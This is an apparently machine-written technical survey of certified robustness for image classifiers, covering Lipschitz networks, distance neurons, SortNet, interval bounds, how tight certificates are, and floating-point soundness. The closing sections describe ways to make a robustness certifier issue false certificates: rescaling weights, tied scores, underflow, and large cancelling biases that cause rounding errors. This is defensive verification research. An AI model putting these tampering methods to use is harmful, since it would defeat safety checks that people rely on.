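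The data allow much larger radii. Any two different vectors of zeros and ones are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest example certifies a radius of 1/2 at every example. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a standard network with a specially designed activation reaches the limit of 1/(2d).

### The fault lies in the weights

Earlier explanations for the weakness of constrained networks blamed activations such as ReLU, which shrink the gradient. The theorem, however, also covers the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. The trouble becomes visible when such a network tries to compute a maximum:

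max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|.

The terms ½(a + b) and ½|a − b| each satisfy the constraint, but adding them takes a row with weights 1 and 1, which violates it because the weights sum to 2. In the Euclidean norm, the network can compute (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2 and add them with weights of 1/√2, so that every row has length 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Euclidean certificates.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the failure as an approximation error. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output of any standard Lipschitz network differs from the k-th largest input value by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large d even the best standard network has a worst-case error barely smaller than that of a constant.

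MaxMin networks can exceed the theorem's limit, but only with enough depth. The total change in the larger of two values, over all pairs of inputs, can be as large as the totals for both values combined, so each MaxMin activation can at most double the total. By the same counting argument, a network with M linear layers and MaxMin between them cannot guarantee a radius above 2^(M−2)/d on such a dataset. For handwritten-digit images with d = 784 pixels, four layers give at most about 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the nearest-example rule.

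A MaxMin network needs at least 13 layers to approximate the k-th largest of 3,072 inputs arbitrarily well, because the required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, d. It needs a depth proportional to d to represent every Boolean function of d variables. The proof of this second result shows that the weights add no expressive power here and that the network reduces to a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit of depth M has at most about 2^(M+1) gates, while most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates. These results are consistent with the universality theorem for GroupSort networks only because that theorem allows unlimited depth.

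Researchers had used MaxMin networks of at most four layers for maximum-norm certificates, because deeper ones are hard to train. On handwritten digits, whose pixels are almost all black or white, such a network certified 2% of the test images at ε = 0.3. An attack reduced its accuracy to 34%, so loose certificates explain only part of the poor result.

### Distance neurons

In their first 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues had already replaced the weighted sum. Their neuron computes

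u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between an input value and the corresponding entry of a trainable vector w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance to w by at most as much. Every neuron in a layer obeys this limit, and the maximum norm of the layer's change is just the largest change in any neuron. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz without any constraint on w, and so is any stack of such layers. The certified radius is half the margin.

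This would not work with Euclidean distances. If four neurons had the same w, moving the input by 0.1 could change each of their outputs by 0.1, which would move the vector of outputs by 0.2.

A distance neuron is nonlinear, so it needs no activation. If the bias and every entry of w equal −c, for a large enough c, the neuron outputs the largest input value, which a standard Lipschitz network cannot do. Two layers can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic, including the median, on a bounded set of inputs. But the direct construction for the median of 101 votes has one hidden neuron for each group of 51 votes, or about 2 × 10²⁹ neurons.

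In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per training example. The first layer measures the distance from the input to each example, and the second outputs, for each class, the negative of the distance to the nearest example of that class. If examples of different classes are more than 2r apart, this network certifies the whole training set at radius r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 (about 27/255), more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. The result does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

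### Training with a smaller p

Distance networks are difficult to train because their gradients are sparse. A neuron's output depends only on the input entry that differs most from the corresponding entry of w, so the gradient is zero for all other entries. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly from random weights, less than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch.

Training therefore began with the p-norm distance, (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which depends on all entries. An entry whose difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| is 90% of the largest has a gradient 0.9^(p−1) times that of the entry with the largest difference. This factor is 0.48 at p = 8 and practically zero at p = 1,000. During training, p increased exponentially from 8 to 1,000, and the final stage used the exact maximum norm. Between layers, the network subtracted the mean but did not rescale the values, because rescaling would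 change the Lipschitz constant.

As a side effect of the relaxation, a layer with d inputs that uses p-norm distances can have a Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p) in the maximum norm. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound for the whole network is about 568. A large margin at this stage therefore guarantees almost no robustness, and much of the margin disappears as p rises.

This explains why the original hinge loss worked badly. A certificate at 8/255 requires a margin of 16/255, and the first version of the network trained with a target of 80/255, but only 1.62% of the training images reached that target. Lower targets gave worse results even on the training set. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to

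λ · cross-entropy(s·g(x)) + min(hinge, 1),

where g(x) are the scores and s is a trainable scale. Cross-entropy keeps pushing margins up while p is small. Its weight λ fades as p grows, leaving the hinge term, which is 1 for every misclassified image and so gives a gradient only for correctly classified ones. With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.3% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.3%.

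### SortNet

The distance neuron uses only the largest difference. SortNet, from the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues, can use all of them. Each unit computes

wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1,

where b is a separate bias vector for each unit and σ is an element-wise activation with slope at most 1. Adding b, applying σ and sorting are all 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, and the limit on w keeps the weighted sum 1-Lipschitz too. With w = (1, 0, …, 0) and the absolute value as activation, the unit is a distance neuron. With all the weight on the 51st position and no activation, a single unit computes the median of 101 votes. GroupSort networks are also a special case.

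Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow, so the practical version fixes the weights at wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. For non-negative values, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum after independently setting each value to zero with probability ρ. The k-th largest value is the maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). Training can therefore replace sorting with a random mask, as in dropout, followed by a maximum.

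With this shortcut, one unit can no longer compute the median, because no ρ puts even 1% of the weight on the 51st value. The practical version still includes the distance neuron (ρ = 0). Training on CIFAR-10 took 14 seconds per epoch, compared with 19 for a distance network.

### Interval bounds for ordinary ReLU networks

The Boolean theorem applies to networks whose layers all obey the norm limit. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum of two non-negative values as a + ReLU(b − a). This function is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, but multiplying the largest absolute row sums of the network's layers gives a bound of 4. Such networks therefore need a different kind of certificate.

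Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box of possible values through the network (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). If the inputs lie within ε of x, the outputs of a linear layer lie in a box centered at Wx plus the bias, with half-widths equal to ε times the row sums of |W|. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the top class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

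With ε = 0.1 in the formula for the maximum, if a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, then b − a is always negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and the bound is the exact range from 0.8 to 1.0. If a = b = 0.5, the method gives 0.4 to 0.8, although the true range ends at 0.6, because it treats a and b − a as independent. Unlike a global Lipschitz constant, interval bounds depend on the input, and they are loose where units can switch on or off. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that no conventional network can achieve perfect interval certificates on a particular dataset of three well-separated points.

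Early methods trained networks to do well on these worst-case bounds. Training on tighter bounds produced worse networks, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to loose bounds giving a smoother training objective. But training on interval bounds alone greatly lowers clean accuracy. Newer methods combine the interval loss, which overestimates the worst case, with the loss on attacked images, which underestimates it. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are on. In the example with a = b = 0.5, it would treat b ≤ a and b > a separately and recover the exact range.

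The latest variants add a teacher network that has had ordinary adversarial training. De Palma's method, CC-DIST, pulls the new network's hidden features towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which instead trains the new network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The teachers are robust against attacks but nearly impossible to certify, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

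### Which approach leads at each radius

The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Each method uses a separately trained network for each radius. The figures for distance networks and SortNet come from the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and those for ReLU networks from Melis and colleagues.

| Network | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance network, hinge loss | 60.3 / 50.9 | 56.8 / 33.3 |
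| Distance network, improved loss | 60.6 / 54.1 | 54.3 / 40.1 |
| SortNet | 66.0 / 56.7 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| SortNet with an ordinary network on top | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.1 / 40.0 |
| ReLU, interval bounds only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| ReLU, bounds and attacks (MTL-IBP) | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
| ReLU, CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 |
| ReLU, AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |

In this comparison from June 2026, ReLU networks lead clearly at 2/255. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than that of the best SortNet, and its clean accuracy is 11 points higher. That SortNet itself relies on interval bounds for its top layers. At 8/255, the plain SortNet of 2022 still leads by 4.6 points in certified accuracy and has slightly higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT.

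At 8/255, a better verifier could not raise AD-CERT to the 40.4% that SortNet certifies. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.7%, and no verifier could certify a larger share of the test images than that. The order among the ReLU methods is much less certain. When Melis and colleagues reran AD-CERT in a second experiment, it certified 35.6% at 8/255, less than 0.1 percentage points above CC-DIST's result in the table.

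The results with interval bounds alone suggest why the lead changes. Adding attacks and a teacher raised certified accuracy by 9 points at 2/255 but by only half a point at 8/255. A larger box lets more ReLU units switch on or off, and each such unit can double the number of cases for the verifier. Training must then rely more on the interval loss, which restricts the network most. SortNet's certificate requires no such case splitting. Its disadvantage at small radii may come from its fully connected layers, since the ReLU networks in the table are convolutional, which suits images better. Zhang and colleagues left a convolutional SortNet as an open problem.

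## How close the certified radius comes to the true one

A Lipschitz certificate is based on the worst case, in which the score falls at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound permits along a straight line from the input to the decision boundary. If the score falls more slowly, or rises again on the way, the true radius is larger than the certified one.

### Where the slack comes from

The simplest examples have two classes and a single score, with the decision boundary where the score is zero. The certified radius is then the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz bound.

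Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds is one reason the certified radius can be smaller than the true one. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by diag(1, 0.1), which keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next multiplies by diag(0.1, 1). Each has spectral norm 1, so the product of the bounds is 1. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1, and the certified radius is a tenth of what that constant would give. Methods that bound several layers jointly, such as LipSDP, can avoid some of this error.

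Even an exact global Lipschitz constant gives too small a radius where the network is flatter than at its steepest point. For example, the score 0.1x + 0.9·ReLU(x − 10) has slope 0.1 up to x = 10 and slope 1 beyond. At x = 5 the score is 0.5 and the decision boundary, at x = 0, is 5 away, but the global constant of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.5.

The certified radius can also be smaller than the true one even when the score has the full slope everywhere, because the score may rise again before it reaches zero. Suppose that in one direction the score falls from 2 to 1, rises back to 2 and then falls to 0, always with slope 1 or −1, and that in the other direction it only rises. The certified radius is 2, but the boundary is at distance 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

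With two or more inputs, the direction of steepest descent can also change along the way. The score max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. At the point (1, 1) the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1. Lowering only x₁ leaves the score at 1, because x₂ is still 1. Both coordinates have to fall to zero, so the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √2, or about 1.41. The certified radius is smaller than this because it doesn't account for the bend in the score along the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

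### What orthogonal layers remove

Suppose every linear layer is orthogonal and has at most as many outputs as inputs, the activations are MaxMin, and the rows of the output matrix are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The gradient of the difference between the scores of classes j and i then has length √2 at almost every input. Backpropagation starts with the difference between two output rows, which has length √2, and multiplying by the transposed weight matrices and reordering entries for MaxMin both preserve that length.

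At every point, the slope in some direction therefore equals √2, the bound that the general certificate uses. Multiplying the layer bounds doesn't overestimate the steepest slope in any region, so only bends and folds can still make the certificate too small.

The condition on the number of outputs matters because a layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve the length of every input, but its transpose shortens some gradients. For example, mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair and keeping the larger value gives |x|/√2, which has a slope of magnitude about 0.71 instead of 1. Image classifiers usually expand three colour channels into dozens in their first layer, so they don't fully meet the condition.

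### Scores that equal the distance

The ideal score is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues point out that this score gives the largest possible certificate and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Any other 1-Lipschitz score with the same boundary is, in absolute value, at most as large as the distance.

They also state that a score F must equal the signed distance near the boundary if F is smooth and has a gradient of length 1 on an open set containing the boundary. Differentiating ‖∇F‖² = 1 gives H∇F = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, so the gradient stays the same as one moves along it. From a point x where F is positive, F therefore falls at rate 1 along the straight line opposite the gradient and reaches zero after a distance of exactly F(x), provided the line stays in that set.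 The certificate guarantees that the boundary is no closer than F(x), so F(x) is the exact distance.

Classifiers designed to have this property are called signed-distance classifiers. Brau and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on them, *Robust-by-design classification via unitary-gradient neural networks* and *Robust one-class classification with signed distance function using 1-Lipschitz neural networks*. The certificate of such a classifier equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Where the smoothness argument applies, a single gradient also gives the perturbation itself, which is a step of length |F(x)| towards the boundary.

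The folded score shows that a gradient of length 1 *almost* everywhere does not guarantee that the certified radius equals the true one. The score has two kinks, but only the valley at distance 1 causes a gap between the two radii. Where F is positive, a kink that bends downwards, like the peak at distance 2, does not cause one. If F is concave along the path to the boundary, a slope that starts at −1 cannot increase, and the Lipschitz constraint keeps it from falling below −1, so it stays at −1 all the way.

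The score max(x₁, x₂) shows both cases. At (−1, −2) the score is −1, so the certified radius is 1, which equals the true distance to the boundary. The certificate is exact throughout the negative quadrant because the distance there is the minimum of −x₁ and −x₂, which is concave. In the positive quadrant the score has a valley along the diagonal, and the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

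### Leino's theorems

On CIFAR-10, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be perfectly accurate and robust at the usual radii, but in 2023 the best deterministic methods certified only about 60% of the test images. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) looked for part of the explanation in the shape of the score functions.

He calls a certification method complete on a family of functions if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, some function in the family has that boundary and the method certifies all of that function's truly robust points. The definition leaves the choice of score function to training. It does not require exact certificates for every function, because no fast method can provide them unless P = NP.

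His positive theorem says that Lipschitz certification is complete on the family of all Lipschitz functions. For a given boundary, let the score of the predicted class at x be the distance d(x) to the boundary, and let all other scores be 0. If two points x and x′ have the same label, their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If they have different labels, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so d(x) + d(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖. The difference between any two scores is therefore 1-Lipschitz. Since the margin at x is d(x), the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary at every point. The earlier proof by Leino and colleagues covered only a finite set of points.

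The theorem depends on using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. The vector of scores in this construction also has Lipschitz constant 1, so the general formula, margin/(√2·L), would certify only about 71% of the true radius.

The negative theorem is that Lipschitz certification is not complete on piecewise-linear networks, such as those with linear layers and ReLU, MaxMin or GroupSort. The points that a Lipschitz method can only just certify at radius ε are those where the margin equals ε times the Lipschitz constant, and in a piecewise-linear network they form flat pieces. But the points at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary form an arc. For the boundary of max(x₁, x₂), the arc in the positive quadrant is √(x₁² + x₂²) = ε, which no finite number of flat pieces can match.

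One failing boundary is enough to prove this, though a piecewise-linear score can be exact for others, such as a single flat boundary. The argument also depends on the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the unit ball is a cube, so the points at a fixed distance from a corner lie on flat faces. The point (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the origin in this norm, and the certificate from max(x₁, x₂) is exact.

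Leino argues that several other fast certification methods share the limitation. Exact verifiers don't have it, but they can take exponential time. Randomized smoothing avoids it because averaging over noise rounds off the corners. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing also produces a Lipschitz score. If p(x) is the probability of a class under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and Ψ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. In the corner example with σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.64 at (1, 1). The true radius of the smoothed classifier, whose boundary has moved slightly, is 1.80, so the certificate covers 91% of it, compared with 71% for max(x₁, x₂).

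### How much capacity a corner needs

A piecewise-linear network can still approximate an arc with many short pieces. Leino argues that this takes capacity beyond what the network needs to represent the boundary and beyond the parameters Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for smoothness.

He illustrates the scale of the problem with a corner where d perpendicular faces meet. With the score max(x₁, …, x_d), no point in the cube of width ε opposite the corner is certified at radius ε, but only the points within ε of the corner lack robustness at that radius. These points make up 79% of the cube for d = 2 but 0.25% for d = 10, so in ten dimensions almost all the uncertified points in the cube are robust. The farthest point in the cube is √d·ε from the boundary. Volume is a rough guide, however, since images don't fill such a cube evenly and may never come near a corner of this kind.

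Leino also trained networks on two-dimensional data placed around the corner of max(x₁, x₂), at a distance equal to the radius to be certified. Two hidden units are enough to represent a boundary that makes every point robust, but not enough to certify every point. A network with 20 units certified more of them, and one with 200 certified nearly all. He concludes that tight certification took 100 times as many units as representing the boundary. But he tested only these three sizes, so fewer than 200 units might have been enough, and all the networks had a single hidden layer.

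With more depth, a much smaller network can round the corner. After MaxMin has sorted (x₁, x₂), the network can rotate the pair and sort it again, which folds the plane once more. With suitable rotations, the output is the largest of several linear scores u·x, where the vectors u have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions between the two axes. Each additional fold halves the angle between neighbouring directions and leaves the boundary unchanged.

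| MaxMin layers, two units each | Angle between directions | Smallest share of the true radius certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 71% |
| 2 | 45° | 92% |
| 3 | 22.5° | 98% |
| 4 | 11.25° | 99.5% |

All the weight matrices are orthogonal, so the layer-by-layer bound stays at 1. The construction extends to many dimensions. For a corner with 1,024 faces, a network can combine the coordinates in pairs, keep one rounded score per pair, and then repeat the process on the scores, for ten rounds in all. With four MaxMin layers per round, the certificate is never more than 5% too small, whereas the plain maximum's certificate can be too small by a factor of 32. Leino's theorem rules out exact certificates for this corner, but 40 MaxMin layers, none wider than 1,024 units, are enough for a good one.

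Training may not find such a solution, and Leino raises two concerns. Training rewards a network for rounding its score only near the training images, so a test image near a similar corner may get no certificate even if it is robust. Networks with too few units also learned a boundary with a blunter corner, which narrows the gap between robust and certifiable points but fits the data less well. Piecewise linearity may therefore partly lower accuracy instead of loosening certificates.

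### Can an activation be smooth and preserve gradients?

Leino suggests developing activations that are smooth and preserve the gradient norm. An activation with as many outputs as inputs cannot have both properties everywhere and still be nonlinear, because a smooth map whose derivative is orthogonal at every point can only rotate, reflect or shift its input.

An activation with fewer outputs than inputs can bring the certified radius close to the true one. One example is the Euclidean norm of a pair, √(a² + b²). Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at zero, and its level curves are circles. In the positive quadrant, it equals the distance to the origin.

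Lai and colleagues used this kind of function, called ℓ2-norm pooling, to reduce the resolution in their ImageNet version of BRONet. Replacing a trainable downsampling layer with it raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 48.8% and CRA at ε = 36/255 from 36.6% to 37.1%. At 72/255 and 108/255, CRA rose by only 0.1 percentage points. They describe the pooling as norm-preserving but did not measure whether it tightened the certificates.

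### Local Lipschitz bounds

A local bound replaces the global constant with K_ε(x), the steepest slope within distance ε of the input, and certifies ε if the margin is greater than ε·K_ε(x). In a ReLU network, one way to lower the bound is to find the units that stay off throughout this neighbourhood and delete their weights before multiplying the spectral norms. In the score 0.1x + 0.9·ReLU(x − 10), the ReLU unit is off for all x below 10, so at x = 5 the slope within a distance of 5 is 0.1. The certified radius grows from 0.5 to 5, the true distance.

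Huang and colleagues trained networks with local Lipschitz bounds in 2021. According to Leino, local methods can match the certified accuracy of global ones, but they certify inputs much more slowly because each input needs its own bound.

Local Lipschitz bounds don't help with bends and folds. If the difference between two scores has a gradient of length √2 almost everywhere, its local constant is √2 in every neighbourhood and gives the same certificate as the global constant. Leino proved that even exact local constants do not make certification complete on piecewise-linear networks. Such a network has finitely many slopes, so the local constant K_ε(x) takes finitely many values and cannot provide the gradual correction that an arc requires.

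### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The true radius of an image classifier is usually too hard to compute, so researchers compare certificates with attacks. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust. Loose certificates can therefore account for at most the difference between accuracy under attack and CRA at the same ε. Some of that difference may instead come from images that a better attack would break.

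Lai and colleagues used AutoAttack to make this comparison for the medium-sized BRONet. The network's clean accuracy was 81.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.3% on CIFAR-100 and 41.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The last column of the table shows CRA divided by accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that withstood the attack and also had a certificate, out of all those that withstood it.

| Test set | ε | CRA (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Share with a certificate |
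|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72/255 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 62% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 45% |

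On CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 6 percentage points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. It may widen because a longer path to the boundary has more room for bends and folds, but the measurements don't separate this cause from others.

The table also shows roughly how far the certified radii fall short of the true ones. On CIFAR-10, about as many images withstood an attack of size 72/255 (69.7%) as had a certified radius of at least 36/255 (69.9%). Interpolation between the certified values matches the attack of size 108/255 to a certified radius of about 54/255, which is the same ratio. At these levels of accuracy, the certified radii are therefore too small by at most a factor of about 2. The factor is about 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on Tiny ImageNet. In the small network with ordinary training that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined in 2018, the median attack was about 80 times as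 large as the median certified radius.

The results of Chiron and colleagues from 2026 suggest that certificates become much looser when the permitted Lipschitz constant L is large. With L = 128, 32.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood AutoAttack at size 0.5, but only 0.8% had a certificate at the much smaller radius of 36/255. Any image that resists all perturbations up to 0.5 also resists those up to 36/255. If AutoAttack's results are close to the truth, at least 32% of the test images are therefore robust at 36/255 but have no certificate. For L = 32, the corresponding figure is 11%. On these images, the margin shrinks much more slowly than L allows.

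The gap is also large when the certificate and the attack use different norms. Under maximum-norm attacks of size 2/255, the larger BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certifying robustness to these attacks through the Euclidean norm requires a radius of 0.43, which at most 42.5% of the images reach. At 8/255, the network kept 21.0% accuracy, but the required radius of 1.74 is too large for its certificates. Lai and colleagues quote results for a network trained with interval bounds, which had 35.4% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 35.3% certified accuracy. Its certificates are almost as tight as possible, but its clean accuracy is only 48.9%, compared with BRONet's 81.6%.

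A small gap can also be a sign that the certificates are unsound. For example, if LipShiFT's dropout correction is invalid, its certificates are too large, which alone would narrow the gap. No attack will reveal such an error as long as the inflated radius is still below the true one.

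## Whether certificates hold in floating-point arithmetic

The proofs behind Lipschitz certificates use exact real arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. A single addition or multiplication can have a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding can make a certificate false by causing the program that computes the Lipschitz constant to return too small a number, or by making the network's scores differ from those in the proof.

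### Spectral norms from below and from above

When a certificate depends on trained weights, as in GloRo, a program has to compute the spectral norm of each weight matrix M. Most programs use power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeats

v ← MᵀMv / ‖MᵀMv‖.

Each step turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The current estimate, ‖Mv‖, never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early can make the certified radius too large.

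Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, repeatedly multiply the matrix by its own transpose:

M₀ = M, Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm ‖Mₖ‖_F is never smaller than the spectral norm of Mₖ, so taking its square root k times gives an upper bound on ‖M‖₂. The bound tightens as k grows because the Frobenius norm combines all the singular values, and repeated squaring makes the largest one dominate.

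The table shows the results of both methods on the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose spectral norm is 1.618034. Power iteration starts from v = (1, 0).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.73205 |
| 1 | 1.58114 | 1.62658 |
| 2 | 1.61722 | 1.61813 |
| 3 | 1.61802 | 1.61803 |

Stopping power iteration after one step gives a norm that is 2.3% too small. In a network with ten such layers, the certified radii would be 26% too large. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radii smaller than necessary. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) proved in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* that Gram iteration converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

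The entries of Mₖ grow or shrink very quickly, so programs rescale the matrix at each step and undo the rescaling at the end. The result is an upper bound in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it can fall slightly below the true norm unless the program also tracks its rounding errors.

### Layers that are only approximately 1-Lipschitz

Certificates for networks with orthogonal layers usually assume L = 1 from the construction without measuring it, so any error in the construction carries over to the certified radius. In SOC, the errors from truncating the series can accumulate across layers. With six terms, they could raise the Lipschitz constant of twenty layers by 1.8%, but with the twelve terms SOC uses after training, they are well below float32 rounding error.

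The instability that Lai and colleagues observed in LOT is more serious because the resulting error has no such fixed limit. Both problems can be fixed by computing an upper bound on the norm of each finished layer and using the product of these bounds, instead of 1, as the network's Lipschitz bound.

Whether LipNeXt's certificates hold in floating-point arithmetic is still an open question. Hu and colleagues trained it in bfloat16, a format with eight binary digits of precision and a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. Low precision in training need not harm the certificates, because one can convert the finished matrices to a more precise format and make them orthogonal again. Running the finished network in bfloat16 is riskier. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, storing a large orthogonal matrix in this format raises its spectral norm by roughly 0.2%. The larger LipNeXt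 models have 32 blocks with three matrix multiplications each, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant would rise to about 1.2. The true constant would probably rise much less, because the errors in different layers are unlikely to all amplify the same direction, but a certificate needs a proof of that. The estimate of 1.2 leaves out the rounding of the values that pass between layers.

### A verified certifier and three flaws in GloRo's code

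Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo. They found three ways to make it certify inputs that are not robust.

One flaw is in the power iteration, where the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of MᵀMv before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless unless the weights are so small that MᵀMv is shorter than about 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step instead of returning to length 1, and the estimated norm comes out too small.

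To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same. About 15 halvings bring a layer with a norm of 1 into the range where the added 10⁻⁹ matters. GloRo's program then reported a CRA of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, for a network whose clean accuracy was 98.45%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images.

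The program also mishandles ties. When it looks for the strongest rival, it excludes every class whose score equals the top score, instead of only the predicted class. If all scores are equal, no rival remains and the program certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on three image datasets.

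The last flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. When weights are about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower end of the float32 range, the computed Lipschitz constants are zero, so every prediction gets a certificate at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a vector of scores at ε, then no input within ε of any input with those scores is classified differently. The proof covers the code as well as the mathematical method, although it assumes some standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates them to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method,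 which approaches the root from above.

On networks that nobody had tampered with, the two programs gave nearly the same results. At ε = 0.3, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images and GloRo's program certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The flaws therefore do not suggest that published GloRo results are far off, but they matter when the weights or inputs come from someone with a reason to cheat.

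Computing the constants with exact fractions took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though certifying a prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its specification also assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

### False certificates from a correct certifier

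Lipschitz certificates are usually too cautious, so their slack might absorb the network's rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests this on the verified certifier and the three networks from the earlier paper. It defines a counterexample as a pair of inputs at most ε apart that the float32 network classifies differently, even though the certifier certified one of them at ε.

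Murray first looked for counterexamples at any radius. His search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then approached the boundary by bisection. It found 30 counterexamples for each network, at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii shrank as the format's precision increased. They lay between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, and between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64, which keeps 53.

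These radii are far too small to matter in practice, so Murray also attacked the certified test images at the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, using only perturbed images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no counterexample for any of the three networks. Their rounding errors are tiny, and most images pass the certifier's test by a wide margin. But the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors are, and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge them.

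Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a second bias in the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, the scores hardly change. In float32, the large bias causes rounding errors that remain after it is cancelled, because neighbouring numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart. For example, adding 0.34 to 900,000 and then subtracting 900,000 gives 0.3125, while starting from 0.35 gives 0.375.

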